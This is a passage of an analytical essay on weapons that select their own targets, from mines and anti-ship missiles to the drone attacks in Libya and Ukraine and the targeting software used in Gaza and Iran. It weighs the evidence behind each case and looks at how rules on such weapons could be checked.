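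The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 goes further by banning any mine designed to explode when a person comes near or touches it, even if a timer limits how long the mine stays active. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the convention. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving.

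### CAPTOR, a mine with a torpedo inside

The US Navy introduced the CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", in 1979. It covered a much larger area than a land mine does. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), written by a former US deputy secretary of defence, the mine was designed to sit anchored to the deep ocean floor with a sonar pointing upwards. The sonar ignored surface ships, but when it picked up the sound of a hostile submarine, the mine released a torpedo that homed in on the submarine without any further human decision.

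The *Mark 60 CAPTOR* page on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the mine an effective range of 8,000 yards, or 7.3 kilometres. If its sonar could detect submarines that far away, one mine covered about 167 square kilometres of sea, roughly 670 times the area of the 500-metre square in the invented tank attack.

Work nevertheless thinks the risk of hitting the wrong target was extremely low, because there were no civilian objects deep under the sea, the mine responded only to a particular type of sound, and friendly and allied submarines would have known to avoid the minefields. This is mostly convincing, but the crew of a neutral country's submarine would not have known where the mines were unless someone had warned them. A submarine also sounds the same after a ceasefire, so a Soviet submarine would still have fitted the target profile once the war was over.

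The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to mines, according to the 2023 version annotated by CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute. As Work points out, CAPTOR is therefore not officially an autonomous weapon, although it otherwise has the attributes of one.

The Navy has retired CAPTOR but wants a successor, Hammerhead, according to Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*. Like CAPTOR, Hammerhead holds a torpedo for use against submarines. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system* reports an order for 188 more Hammerheads, with support equipment, for $229.7 million. The maker should finish the work by October 2028. Hammerhead has better sensors and some means of communication, but the Navy intends it for waters where communication is difficult, so a user could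 not count on being able to stop it.

### The Tomahawk looked for ships that had moved

A mine's user at least knows where the attack will happen. The US Navy wanted the Tomahawk anti-ship missile to hit Soviet ships far beyond the horizon, where neither the firing ship nor the missile could see them at launch. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a February 1981 report by Congress's auditors, gives a range of about 250 nautical miles (463 kilometres) and a cost of $4.4 million per missile. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

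The crew fired the Tomahawk anti-ship missile along a bearing towards the target's estimated position. Work explains that if the missile had found nothing by the end of that flight, it began searching by radar the area the ship could have reached since launch. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile family, describes a winding search path. A receiver picked up radar emissions from enemy ships, and the missile's own radar then locked onto a ship.

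The size of that area depended on the time since the ship was last sighted. At an assumed 880 kilometres an hour, the missile would take about 32 minutes to fly 463 kilometres. In that time, a warship moving at 30 knots could go 29 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,700 square kilometres. If the Navy's last sighting was already an hour old at launch, the circle would be more than eight times as large, because its area grows with the square of the time since the sighting.

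The last column below assumes one merchant ship for every 1,000 square kilometres of sea, which is an invented figure.

| Age of the sighting at launch | How far the ship could have gone when the missile arrives | Area it could be in | Merchant ships in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 29 km | 2,700 km² | 3 |
| 1 hour | 85 km | 22,600 km² | 23 |
| 3 hours | 196 km | 121,000 km² | 121 |

Three hours after a sighting, the ship could be anywhere in an area nearly as large as England. There is still only one target, but the missile could mistake forty times as many merchant ships for it as when the sighting was new.

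The Navy used computers to shorten the delay. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a blog post that takes most of its details on targeting from the naval historian Norman Friedman, describes how they combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finding stations. In the early 1970s a sighting took several hours to reach the firing ship; later it usually took less than an hour. Staff also estimated the target's position from its last known course and speed, which narrowed the search area if the ship had not turned. They then planned a path that gave the missile the best chance of detecting the target without also detecting merchant ships.

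According to Naval Gazing, the missile could fly about 450 nautical miles, but the fuel needed for searching reduced its useful range to about 250. At the assumed speed, the other 200 nautical miles would allow about 25 minutes of searching. That is far less than the life of a mine, but many times longer than the four seconds for which a BONUS submunition searches.

### Why the Navy gave it up

Scharre and Horowitz write in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that the United States retired the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the 1990s. The Navy had never used it in combat. Scharre, among others, has said it was retired because commanders distrusted a missile that might strike the wrong ship.

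GAO reported in 1981 that the Navy's ability to find and target ships beyond the horizon was seriously limited, and that its ability to identify them was "especially weak". The problem was in the surveillance that crews relied on to know where to fire, and a better seeker in the missile would have only partly made up for it.

Naval Gazing reports that in a 1980s simulation, 17 of the 139 missiles fired (12 per cent) hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships. The other 61 presumably hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended ship.

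Hitting the wrong Soviet warship might waste an expensive missile on a less important target, but it would still harm the enemy. A strike on a neutral ship could kill a merchant crew and perhaps bring another country into the war. Of the 78 missiles that hit anything, 70 hit enemy ships and eight, about a tenth, hit neutral ships. That share depends on how much neutral traffic a simulation's designers include, so it could be much higher in a busy strait and close to zero in the middle of an ocean.

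Distrust is therefore a plausible reason for commanders to have hesitated to fire the missile, but it explains the retirement less well. The Navy deployed the missile even though GAO had already published its doubts. GAO had also found that nobody had officially approved the need for the missile and that the threat was relatively low. When the Cold War ended, the Soviet fleet the missile was built to attack stopped being the Navy's main concern, and Naval Gazing writes that the Navy quickly converted the missiles to attack targets on land. Work does not give a reason for the retirement. Most likely the missile's poor accuracy made it easy to give up once the Navy no longer had a pressing use for it.

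Some defenders of the Tomahawk anti-ship missile argued that it would have been valuable even if it often missed, because Soviet captains would have had to expect an attack at any moment from ships they could not see.

The Navy tried to make the Tomahawk anti-ship missile more selective by tuning its receiver to the radar emissions of the intended type of ship. Naval Gazing mentions reports that the receiver could recognise only a radar carried by the Moskva class of helicopter carriers, of which the Soviet Union built just two. Such a narrow setting would exclude most merchant ships, but also most of the Soviet fleet. The receiver also could not detect a ship whose radar was off.

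### The Harpy knows a radar but not its neighbours

The Harpy looks for the same kind of signal on land. It is a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) to attack the radars that guide an enemy's air defences. The user launches it into an area, where it flies a search pattern. When its receiver detects emissions that fit its target profile, it dives on the source and explodes. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous".

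The brochure lists a "longer range" but gives no distance. Palladyne AI, which markets the weapon, says missions last up to nine hours. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz believed it was the only loitering munition in service that selected its own targets.

Radar emissions make a good target profile because few other things transmit like an air-defence radar. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles is also military by nature, whereas a lorry with a warm engine may be civilian. The ICRC's 2026 proposal would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, so it would probably still allow the Harpy to attack radars. The enemy can keep a radar safe by switching it off, but the radar then stops protecting anything, and that may be enough for the attacker.

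The profile does not always show whose radar it is. Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so a profile based only on the type of radar would match both armies' equipment. The user would have to keep the search away from friendly batteries.

More seriously, a receiver tuned to radio emissions gives no information about anything that does not emit them. A mobile radar gives off the same signal whether an army parks it in an empty field or beside a school or a block of flats. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so the legality of an attack depends partly on who is nearby. Even a receiver that never mistook anything else for a radar would not help the user judge this.

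The user could try to judge it before launch, which might be feasible if the search area were desert with no houses. In a populated region, the user would have to consider every place where a radar might switch on during the next nine hours, including places that a mobile radar had not yet reached. Even if a site was empty at launch, the chance that no civilian had arrived nine hours later would be about 1 per cent, assuming the earlier examples' rate of one arrival every two hours.

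A pilot who fires a homing missile at a radar may not see the people beside it either, but the pilot, like an artillery crew, has one known place to check. Limiting the Harpy's search to a small area would remove much of this difference, but it would also sacrifice much of the benefit of a weapon that can stay in the air for nine hours.

### A weapon the Pentagon would not field

American engineers faced a harder problem with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers and then drove away to hide, and afterwards the Pentagon wanted a weapon that could find such launchers. Work says that LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres, for anything that matched its library of targets. Scharre and Horowitz describe it as a weapon against tanks. Whether the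 targets were launchers or tanks, LOCAAS had to distinguish them from civilian vehicles, and that much countryside can contain thousands of those.

Against nearer targets it would have had more fuel left for searching and could have covered a larger area. That is useful for finding launchers, but extra fuel doesn't give the commander more knowledge of the ground being searched. A nearer area may also contain more friendly troops.

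LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. A radio link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack.

Work presents this decision as evidence that the American armed forces will give up weapons they consider too risky, so the explanation suits his argument. The cost of a link may have mattered as much as the danger to civilians and friendly troops. Still, his account connects fear of mistakes to a weapon's cancellation more directly than anything in the record of the Tomahawk does.

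### The Harop puts an operator back

IAI later took the option that the Pentagon had rejected. Its Harop loitering munition sends pictures to an operator, who supervises the attack and can abort it. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) gives an endurance of nine hours, the same figure Palladyne AI gives for the Harpy. A drone can therefore search for as long as the Harpy and still leave the choice of target to a person.

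The Harop's wider range of targets is one likely reason for the change. IAI lists command posts, supply depots, tanks and unmanned boats as well as air defences. Many of these give off no distinctive radio signal, and a command post may be in an ordinary house. The Harop's camera can show an operator the house and anyone standing outside it, whereas the Harpy's receiver would detect neither. IAI advertises the operator's role as a way of "avoiding collateral damage". That is a seller's claim, but an operator with a clear picture, a working link and time to look can call off an attack.

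Later Tomahawks also gave people more control. NAVAIR, the US Navy command responsible for aircraft and airborne weapons, says that crews have been able to redirect one version in flight by satellite since 2004. They can choose among 15 preprogrammed targets or send new coordinates, and the missile can circle while they decide. This version attacks places on land rather than ships, but the satellite link addresses a main weakness of the earlier anti-ship missile, which could not receive new information after launch.

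IAI introduced a design with an operator but still sells the Harpy. It has since combined the two designs in the Mini Harpy, which carries both a camera and a receiver for radar emissions. According to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, the weapon has a range of 100 kilometres and can fly for two hours, and its operator can stop the attack at any stage. IAI advertises it as both "fully autonomous" and able to keep a person in the loop. An army might buy it for the operator's control but have a strong reason to use it without an operator when jamming cuts the link.

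## Libya, Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia: attacks in which a drone is said to have chosen its own target

If an army let a Mini Harpy choose a target without its operator, outsiders might never find out, because the attack would look much the same from the ground and the army would have little reason to announce it. Reporters and investigators have nevertheless described three attacks in which a drone may have chosen its own target. They took place in Libya in 2020, near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar in about 2024, and in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

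News reports called each of these attacks a first of some kind. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher who studies drones, points out in Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* that land mines have killed people for far longer without anyone choosing the victim. The new element would be image software that finds a person or a vehicle for a drone to attack.

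Anyone who claims that a drone chose its own target in an attack has to show that the drone was there, that it could select targets by itself, that it did so in that attack, and that the attack caused the harm. Reporters often treat evidence for one of these points as if it proved all four.

### Libya, 2020

In an offensive that began in late March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, drove Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, wrote that armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. According to the Panel, the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and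 the munition".

This wording leaves open whether any drone chose its own target. The Panel listed ordinary armed drones, autonomous weapons and other loitering munitions together, so it did not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. A drone that does not require a link to its operator may still have one. The Kargu-2 also has a manual mode, and pilots may have flown all those in Libya by hand.

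The Panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) makes this point, as does an article by James Vincent of The Verge, which Rešlová reproduces in a teaching case for law students, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Vincent did write that, according to the Panel, Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the Panel's text, that phrase comes straight after a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to them, so the closest the Panel came to reporting deaths was probably a reference to lost missile launchers.

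The Panel's main task explains some of the vagueness. To show that Turkey had broken the embargo, it only had to establish that Turkey had sent the drone to Libya, not how anyone used it there. Its table of arms transfers lists Turkey as responsible for the Kargu-2 and gives 27 May 2020 as the date of identification. Live Science also mentions Kargu-2 remnants from Libya. This is good evidence that the drone was there, but remnants don't show which mode it was in.

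The same table lists a Harpy, which the Panel identified on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before it identified the Kargu-2. If the identification was right and someone launched the Harpy, an autonomous weapon was searching for targets in Libya that spring, regardless of how the Kargu-2 was operating. However, the Harpy searches for radars, so this would not be an example of software selecting people.

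It is also unclear whether the Kargu-2 could select its own targets. Its maker, STM, had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people. After the Panel's findings became public, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A company can benefit from advertising autonomy and from denying it after a UN investigation, so neither statement is strong evidence of what the drone could do.

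Kallenborn thought the Panel's wording "heavily implies" that machine learning played a part in the attacks. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, thought the drone could have operated autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. He also pointed out that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is closer to what the Panel wrote. The public evidence shows that the drone was in Libya, but not that it selected a target or killed anyone.

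### Chasiv Yar, about 2024

The Ukrainian claim is much more specific, but it comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. It first appeared on 10 June 2026 in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026), Kokhanovskyy described the attack at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy had organised.

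In his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which software searched the area and attacked whatever it recognised as a target. Nobody could see video from the drones or intervene. Afterwards, pilots sent ordinary drones to look at the area and found what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

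If this is true, people chose the area and the kinds of targets to attack, and software chose the particular soldiers and the truck. The target profile seems to have been very broad, since Kokhanovskyy said the drones would destroy everything they found in the area. He apparently didn't say how large the area was or how long the drones could search it, though a small quadcopter's battery would probably have limited the search to minutes.

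The user's information was at least ten minutes old when the search began, and a soldier walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres in that time. Kokhanovskyy said the test took place during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, when Ukraine's own troops might have been moving towards the search area, and nobody could have called the drones back. RBC-Ukraine lists friendly fire and strikes on civilian objects among the main risks of such attacks, and says the attacks need unusually complex planning.

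Kokhanovskyy's part in the test is unclear. RBC-Ukraine writes that his present company had nothing to do with it. According to 24 Канал, nobody has published video or other proof. The date is also unclear. He said the test took place about two years before he spoke, but Ukraine's best-known counter-offensive around Bakhmut, the nearest city, was in the summer of 2023. He may have meant a smaller counter-attack, or he may have been wrong by a year.

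The pilots who checked the area could have seen bodies and a wrecked truck, but not what had caused the damage. Artillery, mines and piloted drones kill soldiers on the same front every day. To connect the bodies with the test, someone would need pictures of the same ground from shortly before the drones arrived.

Even by Kokhanovskyy's account, ten drones hit only about three targets. The others may have found nothing, crashed, missed or struck something already wrecked. None of this would be surprising in a first trial, but it makes the claim that "everything will be destroyed" sound promotional.

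Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story, because Aero Center is developing ALITA, an air-defence system with 64 interceptor drones that two people could run. Ukrainian rules require a person to give the final order to attack, and he says officials are discussing with defence companies whether to relax such restrictions. A story about a successful test helps the companies argue for relaxing them. But the story is also awkward for Ukraine, whose Ministry of Defence bans the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, which makes it less likely that he invented it at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy.

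Gerald Mako writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Ukraine has not confirmed the test and probably won't. A Ukrainian officer, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, told New Scientist that his unit does not use drones that select and strike targets without an operator. He had no part in the test, and his unit's current practice doesn't rule out a single trial two years earlier.

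The claim is plausible, because by 2024 Ukraine was already buying drones with target lock, which need much of the same equipment. But it rests on one man's account, and nobody has published the pilots' recordings or independently confirmed the test.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On the evening of 6 July, a Russian drone exploded at or beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. RegioNews (2026), citing the regional administration, reported that two people died that day and nine were wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. A third person died later. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

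An investigation published by *The New York Times* on 24 August concluded that no person was steering the drone and that its software was choosing what to hit. The newspaper's reporters relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, according to Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet that summarised the findings. The forensic investigators had examined wreckage from this drone and from other Molniya drones, a cheap type that Russia produces in large numbers.

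They reconstructed the attack as follows. About six drones flew towards the city together without transmitting radio signals. Before launch, operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was supposed to find the final target by itself, probably the station's propane tanks, but the drone never reached them. The Insider, another Russian outlet, reports that it failed to get round a building near the station. According to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, it hit the building's wall and exploded.

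Some of this comes from physical evidence, and some of it is inference.

| What investigators reported finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A camera but no antenna | No pilot was steering by radio | The drone could have been flying to a programmed point |
| No radio signals from the group | No drone was sending video to a pilot | The same |
| Stored images of terrain | The drone could find its way by comparing them with its camera's view | Whether it could also recognise a target |
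| Code that listed kinds of object to attack | The software could pick out such objects, including propane tanks | Whether it had picked one before the crash |

Rzeczpospolita points out that missing antennas alone would not prove that the drone chose its target, because it could have been following a pre-programmed route. The code alone would not prove it either, because a drone with target lock may also carry software that recognises objects. Together the two findings are much stronger evidence, because if the software could recognise a propane tank and the drone had no link to a pilot, nobody could have confirmed the choice during the flight. A fibre-optic cable would let a pilot steer a drone that has no antenna, but investigators would probably have noticed the spool.

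It is still unknown whether the software had already selected a tank when the drone hit the wall. The drone may have locked onto a tank behind the building and flown straight at it, or it may have been following its programmed route and not yet started looking for a target. Only a record of the drone's last seconds would settle this, because the code shows only what the software was built to do.

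### Whose wreckage the reporters saw

Ukrainian officials showed the *Times* reporters two other drones, both of which had failed to explode. The reporters photographed a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, inside each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, according to Meduza.

The summaries differ on where the evidence came from. Meduza's account suggests the two intact drones were from the same attack, but Rzeczpospolita writes that they were from earlier attacks. Meduza also reports that experts read the unencrypted computer of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. The Insider instead describes computers from the wreckage of other Russian drones, then mentions data that experts read from "the module".

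If the code came from another drone, the claim that the one at the petrol station was looking for propane tanks depends on both having had the same software. Drones from one production batch normally would, but Russia was apparently still testing the system, and engineers might have loaded different versions to compare them.

Outsiders have confirmed only the hardware. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, which it sells for a few hundred dollars to students and start-ups, among others. The drones therefore carried enough computing power to recognise objects, but this doesn't show what the computer was for. Ukraine's military intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. As far as published accounts show, only Ukrainian experts have read the code. One of them, Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described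 the system as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

Ukraine has an interest in the accusation, but its experts had reported autonomous drones in the region before the deaths. On 3 July, three days before the attack, the Ukrainian news site DSnews.ua (2026) reported a warning from a radio specialist known as "Flash" that Russia was using an autonomous, AI-equipped version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine says the tests there began in May, and its investigators had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, before 6 July.

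Kateryna Bondar, whose research on Ukrainian drones supplied many of the hit rates for target lock, told the *Times* that if the findings are confirmed, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The Insider leaves out that condition, which Rzeczpospolita includes. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. That claim needs qualifying, since Russian mines have also killed people in Ukraine this way.

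This is the only one of the three cases with physical evidence that software was meant to choose the target. There is also strong evidence that the drone was there and caused the deaths. It is likely, but not proven, that this drone was selecting its own target.

### What the operators chose and what was left to the software

According to the investigators, the operators chose the city, the petrol station and the launch time. The makers, or whoever loaded the software, decided what kinds of object the drone would look for. The software then had to find one such object when the drone arrived.

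The software may have made a smaller choice than the headlines suggest. If the target was the petrol station, people had selected it, and the software chose only which part to hit, much as a missile might aim for the thinner armour on a tank's roof. If the target was any propane tank nearby, the software selected it. Which of these happened depends on the area in which the drone would have accepted a match, and the published accounts don't give that area.

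If the software started looking only above a forecourt of 50 by 50 metres, its search area would have been a hundredth of the 500-metre square in the invented tank attack, and smaller than the patch one BONUS submunition searches. If it was looking throughout the last ten kilometres of the flight, in a strip 100 metres wide, it would have covered 400 times as much ground and could have dived on a tank beside somebody's house. The software could be identical in both cases, with a single setting determining whether the weapon strikes a place its user has chosen or searches part of a city.

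Even with the smallest search area, the operators could not have known who would be at the station when the drone arrived. But they could be nearly certain that somebody would be, because a city petrol station is rarely empty in the evening. They could have foreseen the danger to civilians without a better sensor or a shorter search, and avoided it by choosing another target.

For this reason, whether the attack was lawful depends less on the software than the coverage implies. A court could ask whether the station was a military objective, for example because it supplied army vehicles, and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Both questions concern decisions people made before launch, and investigators could pursue them without examining the computer.

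The software's choice of target may not have caused the deaths. If the summaries are right, the drone killed three people because it could not steer round a building. A human pilot with a clear picture might have avoided the building and hit the propane tanks behind it, which could have killed more people.

### Tests on both sides

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the armed forces were also using Crimea to test AI that selects targets independently. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. Deaths may have gone unreported, because Ukrainian investigators and most independent reporters cannot enter Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014.

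The tests also seem to conflict with Ukraine's ban on AI in the final stage of an attack. The ministry may have made an exception for trials, the rule may have changed, or Fedorov may have been describing software that proposes a target for someone to approve. His statement is too brief to tell which, but it makes the Chasiv Yar story somewhat easier to believe, since a ministry that allows such tests in 2026 might have tolerated one in 2024.

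Rzeczpospolita names the V2U, along with the Molniya, among the drones on which Russia is said to be testing autonomous systems around Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider, Russia had before July tested drones that choose their own targets, but nobody had reported any deaths. If a V2U were found without an antenna, investigators would still have to find out, as with a Molniya, whether its computer was recognising targets or only navigating.

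### Why the proof is in the software

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. Someone who sees a drone dive at a truck, either in person or on video filmed from the ground, cannot tell whether a pilot is steering it, a pilot locked it onto the truck before losing the signal, someone programmed it to hit that spot, or its software has just found the truck.

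Wreckage can rule out some of these explanations, but how much a clue is worth depends on how often it turns up in drones that did not choose their targets. A standard rule of probability gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (share of self-selecting drones with the clue / share of other drones with the clue)

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20 per cent) that a drone chose its own target. All the numbers here are invented. If every self-selecting drone lacks an antenna, but so do half of the others, a missing antenna doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. Finding stored terrain images then does not change the odds if drones without antennas carry them equally often whether they choose a target or fly to a fixed point. If every self-selecting drone has code for recognising targets, but only one in twenty of the other drones without antennas does, finding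 that code raises the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent.

Investigators can read that code only if the computer survives, and a drone that works properly usually destroys its own computer. The best evidence therefore comes from drones that failed to explode. If each drone has a 20 per cent chance of failing to explode, again an invented figure, an attack by six drones has about a 74 per cent chance of leaving at least one intact computer. This makes large attacks easier to investigate, although the surviving computer will usually come from a drone that didn't kill anyone.

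Encryption can make even an intact computer useless as evidence. The *Times* investigation has given Russian developers a good reason to encrypt their software, as Ukrainian developers already do. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia may have been available only because the system was still experimental and nobody had protected it.

Even investigators who can read a weapon's code may not be able to tell whether it chose its own target. Many weapons can switch between modes, so the ability to select a target does not show that the user turned it on. In Zaporizhzhia, the missing antenna largely removed this doubt. For a Kargu-2, which has a link to its operator, investigators would need a log of the mode and any human command during the attack.

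### What this means for checking a rule

States negotiating limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva face the same difficulty. If they agreed that a person must select every target, an army accused of breaking the rule could claim that a pilot had marked the target before the signal failed. Its accuser would usually have only fragments as evidence to the contrary. In Small Wars Journal, Mako warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

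Inspectors could examine weapons before anyone uses them, but a week later an army could install a software update that turns a drone with target lock into one that searches for targets. A ban on a visible feature would be easier to check but would cover the wrong weapons. For example, a ban on attack drones without antennas would include those that only fly to fixed coordinates, but would miss a drone that has an antenna and searches by itself whenever jamming cuts the link.

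Records kept on the ground are a more promising source of evidence, because the explosion would not destroy them. Before launch, someone has to enter a destination and load the software. An army could keep a copy of those settings, along with the search area, the search time and the name of the person who approved them. These records would also show what the user decided, which a court would most need to know about the petrol station.

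The obvious weakness of a duty to keep records is that the army under suspicion would hold them. Russia is unlikely to hand over its mission files for 6 July, and Ukraine has not published anything about Chasiv Yar. The duty would still help an army's own lawyers, and later a court with access to captured files or witnesses. It could also make missing records a violation in themselves, so an accuser would not have to reconstruct a drone's last seconds from its wreckage. But an enemy or journalist seeking an answer during the war would usually need to find an unexploded drone with an unencrypted computer, as in Zaporizhzhia.

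## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran: a machine proposes and a person approves

The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antenna that would have let a person confirm its target. Targeting software cannot fire weapons, so a person has to approve the targets it proposes before an aircraft or missile attacks them, but that person may contribute very little to the choice. In Gaza, intelligence officers have described approving names within seconds. In Iran, American staff relied on software to catch mistakes that it may not have been checking for.

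### Lavender and the Gospel

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli news site Local Call, described the Gospel, software that mainly proposes buildings to attack, in November 2023. In a passage that Longreads (2023) reprints, the reporters wrote that the software could generate targets almost automatically and far faster than was possible before. According to Common Dreams' *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza*, they had interviewed seven current and former Israeli intelligence officials, who spoke anonymously.

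In April 2024 the same two outlets described Lavender, a system that proposes people as targets. Fortune (2024) summarises how it reportedly worked. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. Its data included some civil defence workers as well as suspected militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names.

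The score works much like a target profile, except that the software compares the description with records about a person rather than with a sensor reading. If the army lowers the score needed for inclusion, the list grows, just as a looser profile matches more vehicles.

The officers said the army knew that Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate. This probably means that about a tenth of the people on the list were not militants, which would be about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. It is unlikely to mean that the software wrongly marked a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people, because the list would then have held some 200,000 names.

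Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without finding out why the software had marked someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man, according to the article quoted in Longreads (2024). Common Dreams reports that another source, identified as B., said a person had to spend only a few seconds verifying the target.

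That check can catch only women listed by mistake. It would miss a male teacher who shares a militant's name. Suppose a list of 1,000 names contains 100 errors, and 20 of those are women (the 20 is an invented figure). If officers reject all 20, 80 errors remain among 980 names, so the error rate falls only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A fuller check of an hour per name would occupy about 230 officers for a month. An army at war could probably find that many officers, but it would get its targets more slowly.

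### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system to identify operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it also maintains that the software only advises and that people make the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

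The figures for Lavender's list, its error rate and the length of the checks come from unnamed sources. Progressive Hub, which reposted the Lavender article, says there were six, all intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Fortune could not verify their claims. Six such witnesses are better evidence than the one businessman behind the Chasiv Yar story, but they may not have known how other units worked, and the army may have changed its practice after the first weeks.

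The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A database that combines intelligence about a person could also produce a score, and the military might not call that AI. The officers agree that a person approved each target. The main disagreement is over what that approval involved, and the military's general statement that people decide does not resolve it.

Records of the approvals could settle the dispute, especially records of how many names officers rejected. If officers rejected 1 per cent of a list that was 10 per cent wrong, they missed at least nine in ten of the errors, even if every rejection was correct. A high rejection rate would support the military's account, but neither side has published a rate.

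### What Maven did in the war with Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They chose and organised many of these strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir.

Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find possible militant hideouts in drone video. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that by the time of the war it had become a system that combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and rank them by importance. It then works out which unit is best placed to strike a target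 and suggests a weapon and a direction of attack. After the strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

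Accounts differ on how far the software chose the targets. The Decoder, relaying earlier reports, writes that Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day through Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes an even smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. He adds that Maven itself can suggest targets, but that the military's AI mostly helps with unidentified or moving ones, while fixed sites usually come from lists that people have compiled over decades.

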